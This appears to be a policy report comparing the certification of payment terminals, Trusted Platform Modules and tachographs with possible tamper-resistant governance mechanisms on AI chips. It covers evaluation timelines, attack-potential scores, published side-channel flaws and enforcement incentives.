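A laboratory can start evaluating a chip before it is finished, by studying the security design while engineers are still changing it and then running the first attacks on early samples. Starting early matters most for hardware, because a mistake that takes a few days to correct in a design file may require new photomasks and months of delay after manufacture.

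A laboratory involved early would still have to repeat some work when the design changed, and could start physical tests only when samples existed. Early involvement also makes it harder for the laboratory to stay independent, because evaluators who advise on a design for two years may be reluctant to fail it just before launch. As a safeguard, a second team or the certification body's own staff could choose the final attacks.

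### When reuse keeps pace

Suppose an evaluation takes $E$ months and starts $h$ months before a chip first ships. The certificate then arrives $D = E - h$ months after shipment. If the chip works for $L$ months, the share of its life that the certificate covers is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{L}\right)$$

for any $D$ of zero or more. The table uses O'Gara and colleagues' estimate of three years for $L$. For the chip with a reused root of trust, it assumes three months of laboratory work, the top of ENISA's range for a product built on a certified chip, and six months of review. Those figures come from different schemes, and ENISA's is in person-months, so the result is only a rough guide.

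| Approach | Evaluation ($E$) | Head start ($h$) | Delay after shipment ($D$) | Working life covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The H100's actual timing | 29 months | −16 months | 45 months | None |
| Same evaluation, starting at first shipment | 29 months | 0 | 29 months | 19% |
| Reused root of trust, starting at first shipment | 9 months | 0 | 9 months | 75% |
| Reused root of trust, starting six months earlier | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | 92% |

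For the certificate to be ready on the day of shipment, the evaluation must start at least nine months earlier for the chip with a reused root of trust, and at least 29 months earlier for a full evaluation as slow as the H100's. Much of the design might still be unsettled 29 months before shipment.

The root of trust has a timetable of its own. If certifying a new version takes $R$ months and the chipmaker replaces it every $n$ yearly generations, each version can be ready in time only if

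$$R \le 12n$$

and work on the next version starts as soon as the current one enters use. At the H100's 29 months, the chipmaker would have to keep each version for three generations. At the roughly 12 months that Google's storage module seems to have taken, it could replace the root of trust every year, although it would have no time to spare if the laboratory found a flaw.

The first AI chip to go through this process would probably take longer than nine months, because no laboratory has experience attacking a meter or throttle inside a large accelerator. Later evaluations would be faster only if the chipmaker also kept those parts reasonably stable. If each generation had a new throttle design, the laboratory would have to evaluate the throttle from scratch, and it is one of the parts an owner has most reason to attack.

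## Payment terminals: tamper response in mass production

A payment terminal reads a customer's card and PIN, and it erases its encryption keys if someone breaks into it. IBM's coprocessor gave banks the same protection, but a terminal has to provide it at a price small shops can afford. The terminal is also kept by a merchant whom the banks do not fully trust, which makes it a useful comparison for an AI chip whose owner might attack a governance mechanism.

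### How a terminal detects an attack

A terminal handles the customer's card details and PIN, and may also hold the keys that encrypt its messages to the bank. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes the protections in the Ingenico i3300, then one of the most widely used terminals in Britain. Opening the plastic case releases a switch, which breaks a monitoring circuit. Contacts under the top half of the case detect removal of the keypad. One whole layer of the circuit board is a sensor mesh of densely packed conductive tracks, and drilling through a track sets off the alarm. Ingenico also encased the processor in resin and wrapped it in a second, coarser mesh.

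Terminals can erase their keys quickly because they store them in memory that needs constant power, which a battery supplies while the terminal is unplugged. The simplest response to a tamper alarm is to cut that power. However, memory that has held the same key for a long time can retain an imprint of it, and at extreme temperatures the contents can survive for seconds or even minutes without power. A more thorough design overwrites the keys, which requires enough power to finish after the attack has begun.

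The battery can be a weakness if someone has to open the device to replace it. Ross Anderson recalled that many vulnerabilities in the security modules of the 1980s came from maintenance engineers, who could disable the sensors while changing the battery. Manufacturers responded by moving the battery outside the protected enclosure, so that nobody had a legitimate reason to open the enclosure. Data centres also repair their equipment, so an AI chip's enclosure would need to be designed so that repairs never require opening it.

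Erasing the keys cuts a terminal off from the bank but does not protect customers from a fake. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Chip, Pin and Tetris* (2006) quotes the Cambridge researchers' warning that a criminal could replace most of a terminal's hardware and still present it to customers as genuine. Customers have no way to check whether a terminal is genuine, whereas a regulator could check an AI chip's signature.

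A payment terminal that has erased its keys cannot take payments, so the merchant has to replace it. But an AI chip might still be useful without its keys, because it could keep calculating unless its designers had made the calculations depend on something that the tamper response erased.

### The PCI requirements

The card networks set the rules for terminals through the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council. According to its *Device Testing and Approval Program Guide* (2020), the Council's members were then American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa. The terminal scheme is part of the PIN Transaction Security (PTS) program. A vendor takes its terminal to a laboratory that the Council recognises, and the Council lists the product publicly if it passes.

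Version 7.0, the current version of the requirements, made 59 changes to the previous one after two rounds of industry comments in 2024 (Malone, *Just Published*, 2025). PAX Technology claimed the first approval less than seven weeks after publication (*PAX Leads Industry as First Payment Terminal Manufacturer*, 2025). PAX had probably prepared during the comment period, but this was still much quicker than the H100, which took 52 months from announcement to certificate.

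Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements, v6.1* (2022), a terminal that detects a break-in must become "immediately inoperable" and erase its sensitive data. Its sensors must detect drills, lasers, solvents and attempts to open the case or reach inside through the ventilation holes. The terminal must test itself at least once a day and reject firmware without a valid signature. It must also have no hidden functions, a rule that buyers of AI chips would probably welcome.

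The Council accepts that "virtually any physical barrier can be defeated with sufficient time and effort". It therefore sets minimum attack-potential scores, much as smart-card evaluation does. The scores vary with the value of the secret. These are the main ones in version 6.1, and version 7.0 may have changed some of them:

| What the attacker is after | Minimum total score | Minimum score for exploitation |
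|---|---|---|
| Keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Keys that protect card account data | 26 | 13 |
| PINs, through a bug in the keypad | 26 | 13 |
| PINs, from sound, emissions or power use | 26 | 13 |
| Data in the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Control of the screen, to trick customers into typing a PIN at the wrong moment | 18 | 9 |
| Account data from a magnetic stripe or contactless card | 16 | 8 |

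The second column of scores fixes a problem with the smart-card scale, on which a chip can pass because an attack is hard to find even if it is easy to repeat. If finding an attack scores $I$ points and carrying it out scores $E$, a terminal's PIN keys must satisfy both

$$I + E \ge 35 \quad \text{and} \quad E \ge 15.$$

An attack that scored 31 for identification and 4 for exploitation would reach the required total of 35 points, but the terminal would still fail. A regulator could copy this rule directly. But it could not compare that total with the 31 points required for a smart card at AVA_VAN.5, because the Council has its own scoring guide. The Council also scores only the "initial exploitation", so the score does not account for later attacks becoming easier, as they may for an owner who has already defeated a thousand AI chips.

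The assumed attacker is close to the one a regulator would worry about, since the rule on sound and emissions applies even if the shop assistant helps the attacker. The equivalent rule for keys is vaguer, because it requires only that nobody can "feasibly" recover them from emissions or power use and sets no minimum score.

According to Malone, version 7.0 also lets a terminal keep some keys after an attack instead of erasing them, if extracting a key would destroy the component that uses it and if the system has forward secrecy, meaning that a stolen key does not reveal earlier messages. This exception is reasonable for payments, but it would be dangerous for location verification, because an owner could destroy an AI chip to extract its key and then forge replies.

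### Terminals, security modules and card chips

The Council has separate requirements for the hardware security modules that banks and payment processors use. A fifth version of those requirements was due in 2026, according to Valentin Averin of Foregenix, a security assessor. EMVCo, which the card networks jointly own, evaluates the chips in payment cards. A purchase may therefore depend on a card chip, a terminal and a bank's security module that each passed a different evaluation.

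The requirements for payment terminals are a better starting point for AI chips than those for bank security modules, because they treat the person holding the device as a possible attacker. This is so even though an AI chip sits in a data centre, as a bank's security module usually does.

They also allow a vendor to build a terminal from a keypad, card reader or processor that the Council has already approved. The laboratory then checks that combining the parts has not created new weaknesses, as in a composite evaluation under Common Criteria.

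### Two approved terminals that failed

Drimer and colleagues tested whether approved terminals met the requirements for approval. They bought two Ingenico i3300s and two Dione Xtremes, made by a company that the American manufacturer Verifone by then owned. Each cost less than $20 online. A new terminal probably costs far more, but a criminal could practise on one bought this cheaply.

Both models had passed Visa's evaluation, which predated the Council's current requirements. A terminal could pass if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device. It could also pass if planting a bug to steal PINs would cost that much, take more than ten hours or trigger the tamper detection. The researchers found that neither model met any of these conditions.

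The bank's keys were fairly well protected in both terminals, but the connection between the customer's card and the terminal carried the PIN and card details without encryption. The sensors did not adequately protect this connection, so an attacker with basic technical skills could read the data without triggering an alarm and use it to make a working magnetic-stripe copy of the card. The team demonstrated this in a London shop for the BBC, with the consent of the shop's owner and of the journalist whose card they used.

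Encryption would have protected the PIN on that connection from someone who was only listening. But British banks had chosen cards that could not do the necessary calculations. Drimer and colleagues estimate that this saved about $1 a card across 70 million accounts. Each terminal maker therefore had to protect the connection physically. The researchers doubt that any small, cheap terminal could do so. If they are right, the laboratories were testing against an unrealistic requirement.

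An engineer who had worked on a closely related product supported this explanation. Each part of that product met or exceeded industry best practice, but the designers had no guidance on how it fitted into the security of the whole system. The main specifications for chip payments, with their test documents and Visa's additions, ran to more than 3,600 pages. Drimer and colleagues proposed a short public document that would trace each secret across every boundary it crosses. An equivalent for an AI chip might trace a meter reading from the circuit that counts operations to the regulator's server. It might also show that signing the reading at its source is cheaper than guarding every wire.

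### How the certifiers and vendors responded

The team sent a draft to the certifiers and vendors in November 2007. Visa and Ingenico did not answer its questions. Verifone passed responsibility to Visa, APACS (the British banks' trade association) and GCHQ (the intelligence agency that then oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain).

APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler options and that few terminals had been compromised. The researchers replied that they knew of two criminal cases involving alleged eight-figure thefts. Even if other frauds were easier, that would not show that the terminals had met Visa's requirements.

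APACS had also approved the Ingenico terminal after what it called a Common Criteria evaluation. GCHQ pointed out that the terminal was "evaluated" but not "certified". A laboratory had examined it, but no government certification body had reviewed the work, and APACS would not name the laboratory. GCHQ said it would object only if someone falsely claimed that a product was certified. A regulator for AI chips would therefore need to control who could use the scheme's name. Otherwise, a chipmaker could describe a private evaluation in nearly the same words as an official certification.

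The researchers suspected a deeper problem, which was that laboratories faced too little discipline. Vendors chose and paid them, and the authorities appeared never to have removed one from their approved lists. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay outsiders $10,000 for each vulnerability found in a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, so that a body that approved careless laboratories would lose money. The idea would suit AI chips, although researchers could not buy them for $20, as they could payment terminals, and would probably need the chipmaker or a government to supply samples.

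### What changed in the requirements

Later versions of the PCI requirements address several of these problems, although the timing alone does not prove that the study prompted the changes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Security Requirements v3.0* (2010) included requirements for protecting account data. By version 6.1, a terminal had to encrypt card details as soon as it read them or process them inside its secure controller. The card reader had to meet its own minimum attack score, and the card slot had to be in the customer's view, with no space for a foreign object beside the card.

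Version 6 also added guidance for laboratories on analysing how valuable data flows through a terminal, which resembles the researchers' advice to trace secrets across boundaries. Grant Thornton, an advisory firm that compared the versions for New Zealand's payments industry, linked the changes in version 5 partly to the vulnerability of outdated firmware.

The connection to the card is still comparatively weak. Version 6.1 permits a terminal to send an unencrypted PIN to the card if the whole path is physically protected, and it requires only 20 points for an ordinary card reader, compared with 26 for the keypad.

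The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Requirements Changes from v5.1 to v6.0* (2020) records that the Council dropped its requirements for detecting a device's removal from its place of installation. A regulator of AI chips might want to keep such requirements, because detecting removal could be one of the most useful things a sensor does for a mechanism that depends on a chip's location.

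### Expiry and forced retirement

Approvals of terminals expire on a date set by the version of the requirements that the vendor met. The Council normally plans a new version every three years, although almost five passed between versions 6 and 7. A table from NCR Voyix (2025), which sells payment systems to shops, shows how often the Council has postponed the expiry dates:

| Version | Published | Original expiry | Expiry after extensions |
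|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2010 | April 2020 | April 2021 |
| 4 | June 2013 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
| 5 | September 2016 | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| 6 | June 2020 | April 2030 | April 2032 |

The original expiry date for version 6 can be calculated from the two one-year extensions that the PCI Security Standards Council announced in *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2024) and a bulletin of the same name (2025). The second bulletin also let vendors seek new approvals under version 6 until 30 June 2026, giving them a year to adapt their designs to version 7. For version 5, the council's *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) cited companies' difficulties in deploying replacements.

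A terminal keeps working after its approval expires. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?* leaves each card network to decide whether merchants can still buy or use it. According to VikingCloud, a compliance firm, Visa set a date after which merchants could no longer install version 3 terminals, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Tevora, another compliance firm, describes an exception that allows expired terminals for up to five more years in approved systems that encrypt card data all the way to the payment processor.

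New Zealand's rules are stricter. Payments NZ, which sets the country's payment rules, publishes a *Device Register* (2025) that gives each model a last date for new connections and a later "sunset" date for its retirement. For one version 4 terminal from the manufacturer Castles, those dates were April 2024 and April 2026, so merchants had two years to replace it after banks stopped connecting new ones.

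These approval periods are too long for AI chips. Terminals under each version remain approved for more than ten years after the version is published, over three times O'Gara and colleagues' estimate of an AI chip's working life. The separate limit on firmware is a closer fit, at most three years under version 6. Even that could cover a chip's whole life, so a regulator would need a shorter period. It should also expect owners to ask for extensions, since the payments industry has obtained at least one for each of the last four versions to expire or receive an expiry date.

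### Refusing to connect a device

A merchant has a strong reason to replace a terminal that the card networks no longer accept, because the terminal earns money only while it can reach them. The networks can instruct the merchant's bank to stop accepting the terminal's transactions, so they do not have to find the device or send anyone to the shop.

AI chips do not have this dependence by default. A data centre can train a model without an outside connection, and the finished model is valuable wherever it was trained. An uncertified chip would still run even if a regulator forbade its use.

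Renewable licensing would make chips depend on the regulator's continued approval, but each chip's own throttle would have to enforce a refusal. If an owner could bypass the throttle, the regulator would be in a worse position than a card network, which still controls its own computers when a criminal controls the terminal. Cloud customers who need proof of compliance could provide a partial substitute by refusing to rent chips that failed an attestation, but this would not help with a company that used its own chips.

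### Making someone pay for failure

Card networks' rules determine whether a bank or a merchant pays for a given fraud, so the party that pays has a reason to demand secure equipment. Vendors can also lose business if their terminals are compromised. Drimer and colleagues describe how Shell withdrew chip terminals from its British petrol stations in 2006 after criminals tampered with some of them. The supplier, Trintech, sold its terminal business to Verifone and left the market.

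According to the same study, American law protected customers from much card fraud, but European banks often accused victims of carelessness or even complicity. Banks selected the approved terminals and merchants bought them, but customers, who had no choice of terminal, could have to pay for the fraud. When banks can shift losses to customers in this way, a certificate may do more to help a bank avoid blame than to prevent fraud.

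Since an AI chip's owner might profit when a governance mechanism fails, legislators would have to create the liability that payment contracts already contain. Suppose that evading a rule is worth $g$ per chip, and that the regulator catches a cheating owner with probability $p$. A fine of $F$ per chip outweighs the expected gain only if

$$pF > g.$$

If evasion were worth $20,000 per chip and the regulator caught one cheat in twenty, the fine would have to exceed $400,000 per chip to deter it. Small firms might be unable to pay, and foreign ones might refuse. A deposit from the owner before delivery would be easier to collect. Making the chipmaker liable as well would give it a reason to prefer a strict laboratory, as long as the liability was large compared with its profit from the sale.

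None of this would have much effect on a state that had decided to break an agreement, because its rivals could stop supplying it with chips but could not make it pay financial penalties.

### Measuring fraud

Banks can tell roughly how well their defences work, because fraud appears in their accounts. Customers check their statements, and if several victims used the same shop, the bank can investigate that shop's terminal. APACS reported £72.3 million of losses from counterfeit British cards in the first half of 2007, up 37% on the year before. Such figures are imperfect, partly because a bank may not record a fraud when it blames the customer, but they still show large changes.

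A successful attack on location verification would produce only a normal-looking reply, and no customer would complain. A lack of reported failures could therefore mean either that the mechanism was secure or that owners were defeating it undetected. To tell which, the regulator would need evidence from a source other than the chip.

Random inspections could provide some. If owners had tampered with a fraction $f$ of the chips in a large fleet, and inspectors could always recognise tampering, the probability of finding at least one such chip among $n$ chosen at random would be

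$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 1% of the chips had been tampered with, inspecting 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors would need access to the chips and some form of tamper evidence. The owner would also have to produce the particular chips the inspectors chose, since an owner who picked the sample could leave out the altered ones. A missing chip would be a warning that someone had moved it.

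### Limiting the gain from one device

A compromised terminal exposes the cards that customers use in one shop. The theft can be lucrative, since a small recorder can store thousands of transactions, but banks can cancel the cards once they trace the problem. To steal from customers elsewhere, a criminal needs access to more terminals, each with a merchant who might notice the tampering.

One compromised AI chip is also of limited use, because training a large model takes thousands. If defeating each chip cost $25,000, as Visa's old rule required for terminals, an owner would have to spend $250 million to defeat 10,000 of them. A regulator might consider that enough to deter a company, though probably not a wealthy state.

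The $25,000 cost in this calculation may be too high for later chips, because the owner could reuse equipment built for the first hundred. A laboratory would therefore have to estimate the cost of defeating a whole fleet, including any savings from automation.

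## The Trusted Platform Module: a certified component for attestation

A computer can hold a genuine key and still run altered software, so a remote party needs attestation to check what software the machine has started. In ordinary computers, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) usually provides it. A TPM holds keys, records measurements of the software that starts, and signs the record for the remote party. It is the closest mass-market equivalent of the component an AI chip would need to sign location replies or workload counts.

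The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the TPM specification. Its *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) describes the typical TPM as a single chip with its own processor and memory, attached to the rest of the computer by a slow connection.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a company wants to check an employee's laptop before letting it onto the internal network.

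The check depends on the TPM factory, where the maker gives each chip an endorsement key, a private key that identifies the chip, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. At the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST), a secure machine generates the key, and a server stores an encrypted copy until the production line writes it into the chip (Collart, 2026, *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM Firmware 1.771 ST33TPHF2XI2C TPM Firmware 2.771*). The private key has therefore existed outside the chip, so anyone who relies on the chip also relies on ST's factory.

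The TPM then creates a separate attestation key for signing reports. To register this key, the company's server sends a secret that only the holder of the endorsement key can decrypt. The TPM should release the secret only if it also holds the attestation key, so returning the correct secret shows that the attestation key is inside a genuine TPM.

When the laptop starts, the first code to run calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the next program before handing over control. That program does the same for the one after it. Each fingerprint $m$ goes to the TPM, which combines it with the value $P$ already in one of its registers:

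$$P_{\text{new}} = H(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. If three programs with fingerprints $a$, $b$ and $c$ start in that order, the register ends at $H(H(H(0\,\|\,a)\,\|\,b)\,\|\,c)$, and changing any program changes the result. Malicious code that runs third cannot remove its own fingerprint, because the second program recorded it before the malicious code started.

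The server sends the laptop a random number. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The laptop returns the signature and a log of the programs that started. The server checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log and compares the fingerprints in the log with a list of approved versions. If everything matches, the laptop gets access.

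The weak point is the first code to run, which is in the computer's own firmware, outside the TPM. The profile calls the TPM a "passive device controlled by the software running on the computer system". If that first code reports false fingerprints, the TPM will sign a false record. The record also covers only what the computer measures, usually its start-up, so it may not show that an attacker took over a program later.

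### What the certificates cover

Trusted Computing Group's *Certification* (2015) requires a TPM to have a Common Criteria certificate and pass tests of whether it follows the specification before it can appear on the group's list of certified products. Only members can apply, and they run the specification tests themselves with the group's automated software. The group reviews the results but does not confirm that the maker ran the tests properly on the actual product, according to its *PC Client TPM Certification* (2015). This shortcut is tolerable for a PC component because computer makers would soon notice a TPM that mishandled standard commands, but a regulator could not count on AI chip buyers to complain about a faulty throttle.

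The security evaluation is more demanding. The profile requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4, so a TPM must withstand an attacker with moderate attack potential. This is one grade below that of Google's H1D3. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2015), recorded the same grade for the first TPM 2.0 profile. It certified the current profile in April 2026 (ANSSI, *Rapport de certification EUCC-3090-2026-26*, 2026).

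The Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton holds a typical certificate, listed in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. Nuvoton sponsored the evaluation, the commercial laboratory SERMA carried it out, and the certificate is valid from April 2024 to April 2029.

The profile lists sixteen threats, including physical attack by someone who may be a hostile user of the TPM. This is unusually close to what a governance mechanism needs. However, the evaluation covers the TPM only up to its delivery to the computer maker, so it does not cover how that company connects the TPM or protects the first code the computer runs. ST's security target likewise excludes the drivers and other software on the host computer.

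The TPM can also accept new firmware after delivery, and the new version might not be certified. The profile requires only that users know which version they have and whether it is certified.

Similar chips rate differently under FIPS validation. NIST's *Certificate #4702* (2024) places two ST TPMs at Level 1 overall. NIST's *Certificate #4737*, an interim validation that expires in July 2026, gives related models Level 3 for physical security but still Level 1 overall. Yet STMicroelectronics advertises that the same family passed AVA_VAN.5. A regulator that set a minimum overall FIPS level without checking the individual areas might reject a chip with unusually good evidence of attack resistance. Both certificates mark non-invasive security, the area that includes side channels, as not applicable.

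### Separate chips and firmware TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the computer's circuit board. A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected part of a larger processor or on its security controller. An integrated TPM is between the two, with dedicated circuits inside a larger chip.

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) notes that most discrete TPMs have Common Criteria certificates. Firmware TPMs generally do not, which the firmware developer 3mdeb (2021) attributes to vendors' reluctance to show certifiers their source code. The controller behind Intel's firmware TPM did obtain a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 validation, according to Intel's *Choose the Right TPM Type for Your Use Case*. Intel also acknowledges that many customers still insist on TPMs certified by the Trusted Computing Group, which is one reason it continues to support discrete chips.

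Discrete chips send messages over wires on the circuit board, where someone with physical access may be able to read or interfere with them. Intel observes that attackers have been shifting their attention from the TPM to this link. The TPM specification includes a way to encrypt the messages, but the host's software has to use it, and 3mdeb reports that it rarely does. A TPM can therefore meet every claim in its security target while the computer around it exposes the secrets the TPM releases.

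Building the TPM into an AI chip's processor package would remove the exposed link and stop an owner from moving the TPM to another board, but in PCs the built-in versions are the least likely to have been through a Common Criteria evaluation. Using a discrete certified TPM would be easier, but the owner could leave it in an approved data centre and ship the accelerator elsewhere. PC makers can issue a certificate that ties a TPM to a particular computer, which helps a buyer check where the TPM belongs but does not physically prevent anyone from separating the two.

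### TPM-FAIL

Moghimi and colleagues measured how long the TPMs in eight computers took to produce signatures. Five had Intel's firmware TPM and the others had discrete chips from ST, Infineon and Nuvoton. On the Intel and ST products, ECDSA signatures took slightly less time when the secret number used to create the signature was short. The researchers could calculate the private key from many signatures and their timings.

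| TPM | Attacker's access | Signatures needed | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST discrete chip | Administrator on the computer | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator on the computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user on the computer | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Another machine on the local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

The paper concludes that a remote attack can extract keys from a certified TPM, but its experiments do not quite support this. The remote attack worked on Intel's firmware TPM, whereas the product with the Common Criteria certificate was ST's chip, which the researchers broke only with administrator access. That requirement matters a great deal on a company laptop but would matter much less on an AI server, where the owner is the administrator.

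ST's chip had been certified at EAL4+ under the TPM profile and at Level 2 under FIPS 140-2. The profile explicitly required protection against timing attacks, so the flaw was within the scope of the evaluation. It is harder to excuse than EUCLEAK, which needed expensive equipment to measure faint emissions. The TPM-FAIL researchers used an ordinary computer's clock, and cryptographers had known for decades how to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. TPM-FAIL describes the flaw as the second failure of Common Criteria evaluation for TPMs, after ROCA, and recommends an evaluation process that keeps changing as attacks improve.

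Infineon's TPM also took varying amounts of time to sign, but the team found no way to exploit the variation. This may have been the leak that Roche later exploited in EUCLEAK. If so, an early warning had been public for about five years.

The repairs took several months. The researchers told Intel about the flaw on 1 February 2019, and Intel traced it to an outdated version of its encryption library. Intel released an update on 12 November. STMicroelectronics learned of its flaw in May and supplied a corrected version, which the researchers had tested successfully by September. The company's *Information on ST's TPM firmware update* lists the fixed firmware, but users had to get it from their computer's manufacturer.

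### Shared code and the problem of checking a repair

The Trusted Computing Group also publishes reference code that TPM makers can use in their products. In August 2026, CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) disclosed two flaws in this code that Intel researchers had reported. One could let an attacker present a key held outside the TPM as if it were inside. The other, a timing leak in RSA decryption, could expose the secrets used to register attestation keys. Either flaw could let an attacker forge attestations. The attacker needs privileged access to the TPM, which an AI chip's owner would again have.

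The timing flaw affected every revision of the reference code up to and including a 2025 version, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026). Both flaws affected AMD and Intel. Of the other 35 organisations that CERT listed, four were unaffected. The status of the remaining 31, including Nvidia, was still unknown on 12 August.

ST's discrete chips had the timing flaw too. STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) lists new firmware for one later family and says that ST's newest chips are unaffected. For older models, including the one whose elliptic-curve signatures were vulnerable to TPM-FAIL in 2019, ST offers only workarounds, such as using elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA for decryption.

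ST seems to have handled recertification better than Infineon did after EUCLEAK. CERT notified ST on 20 April. By 21 May, ST had written a security target for the repaired firmware and revised it to address the evaluation laboratory's comments. This was almost three months before the public disclosure. A regulator could ask for the same, so that a laboratory examines a repair while the flaw is still confidential.

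An outside verifier also needs a way to tell that a TPM has been updated, since a faulty TPM might report this falsely. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) describes a recent feature that ties the TPM's keys to its firmware. When someone installs a repair, the TPM switches to a new key, and a part of the TPM that the update does not replace can certify that key. The verifier can then recognise a repaired TPM without trusting the firmware's own report. Older TPMs need a more complicated exchange.

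The guidance also warns that some TPMs may allow a return to old firmware, so it recommends checking for the flaws as often as practical.

While an update is still spreading, servers can help block the RSA attack by setting a deadline for replies. The attack needs roughly one operation for each bit it recovers, or about 2,048 for a full message. A TPM that takes 0.1 seconds per operation can perform at most 1,000 in 100 seconds, so a server that rejects replies after 100 seconds defeats the attack on that TPM. Location verification already involves timing replies, so a regulator could easily add a deadline when registering chips.

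### From government purchases to Windows 11

Governments were early customers. In an undated announcement reproduced in Electronic Specifier's *Infineon's TPM Security Chips Receive Global TCG and Common Criteria Certification*, Infineon claims to have made the first TPM to pass the Trusted Computing Group's certification and mentions approval by the UK government. In 2007 the US Department of Defense began requiring TPMs in new computers, which gave companies a reason to include them in business laptops. Microsoft made TPMs attractive to ordinary users by using them to protect the keys for BitLocker, its disk encryption.

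The cost of a separate TPM chip discouraged manufacturers from putting one in every PC. Intel says it saved them money by building the TPM's functions into its own hardware. When Microsoft announced in June 2021 that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0, many existing computers already had a suitable firmware TPM, although some owners had to switch it on.

Windows 11 made the TPM nearly universal in new PCs, but it accepts firmware TPMs and does not require a Common Criteria certificate. A law that required every AI chip to have a location mechanism, without specifying how to evaluate it, could also lead to wide adoption without certification. Chipmakers would probably choose the cheapest version that met the rule.

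### Whom the module serves

Critics objected to trusted computing long before most people had a TPM. In the early 2000s Ross Anderson and the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, who called it "treacherous computing", argued that the technology would let media and software companies control what people did with their own machines. For example, a film company could refuse to send films to a computer with an unapproved player, or a software company could keep rival programs from opening its documents.

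The designers replied that a TPM cannot stop any program from running. It responds to commands, and its owner can leave it switched off. They also tried to protect privacy by letting a TPM use different attestation keys for different services and by including an optional method for proving that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. The current protection profile still supports that method.

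This reply is accurate about the chip but does not fully answer the objection, because an outsider can make attestation a condition of service. For example, the video game *Valorant* requires an active TPM on Windows 11 as an anti-cheating measure. Owners can still switch the TPM off, but they lose access to the game.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override, which would let the owner instruct the TPM to sign any report, even a false one. Malware could not do this without the owner's authority, so the TPM would still protect its owner from intruders, but outsiders could no longer rely on it to check on the owner. The Trusted Computing Group did not adopt the idea.

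A governance mechanism on an AI chip would fail in its purpose if the owner could override it. The mechanism would give a regulator the kind of outside control that critics of the TPM objected to, so its supporters could not use the TPM designers' best defence, that the owner stays in control. Legislators would have to argue that the restriction is worth imposing.

### China's own module

China's government worried instead about depending on a foreign security component. Chinese rules restricted foreign encryption products, and Chinese institutions developed an alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module. It does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese encryption algorithms. China promoted this module at home and opposed making the TPM an international standard, but the standard was adopted in 2009.

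TPM 2.0 later let manufacturers choose among algorithms, including Chinese ones, so a company could design one chip for China and other markets. It also became an international standard. But the Common Criteria profile requires algorithms from US government standards, such as AES and SHA-256, so a module that offers only Chinese algorithms cannot meet it.

An agreement between rival states could run into the same dispute. Each state might accept the general design of a governance mechanism but insist on its own algorithms, chipmakers and laboratories. Supporting both sets of algorithms is relatively easy, but even with a shared technical standard, persuading one state to accept a certificate from a laboratory the other controls is much harder.

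### What would carry over to an AI chip

The TPM shows that competing chipmakers can build a small security component to a common profile, and that computer makers will install it without evaluating it again. Its certificates cover several functions that all three governance mechanisms need, including key storage, signatures and protected updates. An AI chipmaker could start from the TPM profile and raise the requirement to AVA_VAN.5, which ST says its newer chips have already met.

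But a TPM records what other parts of the computer report to it. It cannot itself count an accelerator's operations, and although it could hold a valid licence, it could not slow a chip that lacked one. The TPM profile has no requirements for linking the TPM to a meter and a throttle, or for keeping a chip slow when the TPM is missing or switched off.

The TPM's record in PCs is also a weak guide to how heavily the component would be attacked on AI chips, because most PC owners want the TPM to protect their files and passwords from thieves and have little reason to attack it themselves. The protection profile allows for a hostile user, but PC owners have rarely tested that assumption on the scale that owners of AI chips might.

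## The digital tachograph: a certified device that monitors its owner

The tachograph is a recorder that shows European police how long a truck driver has been at the wheel. EU law requires trucking companies to buy the device, keep it in their trucks and hand over its records, even when the records could lead to a fine. Unlike most PC owners, some of these companies want to defeat a security device they own, so the tachograph is one of the closest precedents for a governance mechanism on an AI chip.

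Drivers may normally spend at most 9 hours a day and 56 hours a week at the wheel, with a 45-minute break after no more than four and a half hours. These limits apply to goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and to larger buses, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). The Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) puts staff at 30% to 40% of a trucking company's operating costs, so a company that keeps its drivers on the road longer can undercut its rivals.

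### From paper discs to satellite positions

Older trucks recorded driving time on a waxed paper disc. New trucks have had to carry a digital tachograph since May 2006 and a "smart" one since June 2019. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the smart tachograph uses satellite signals to record the truck's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings and where the truck loads and unloads.

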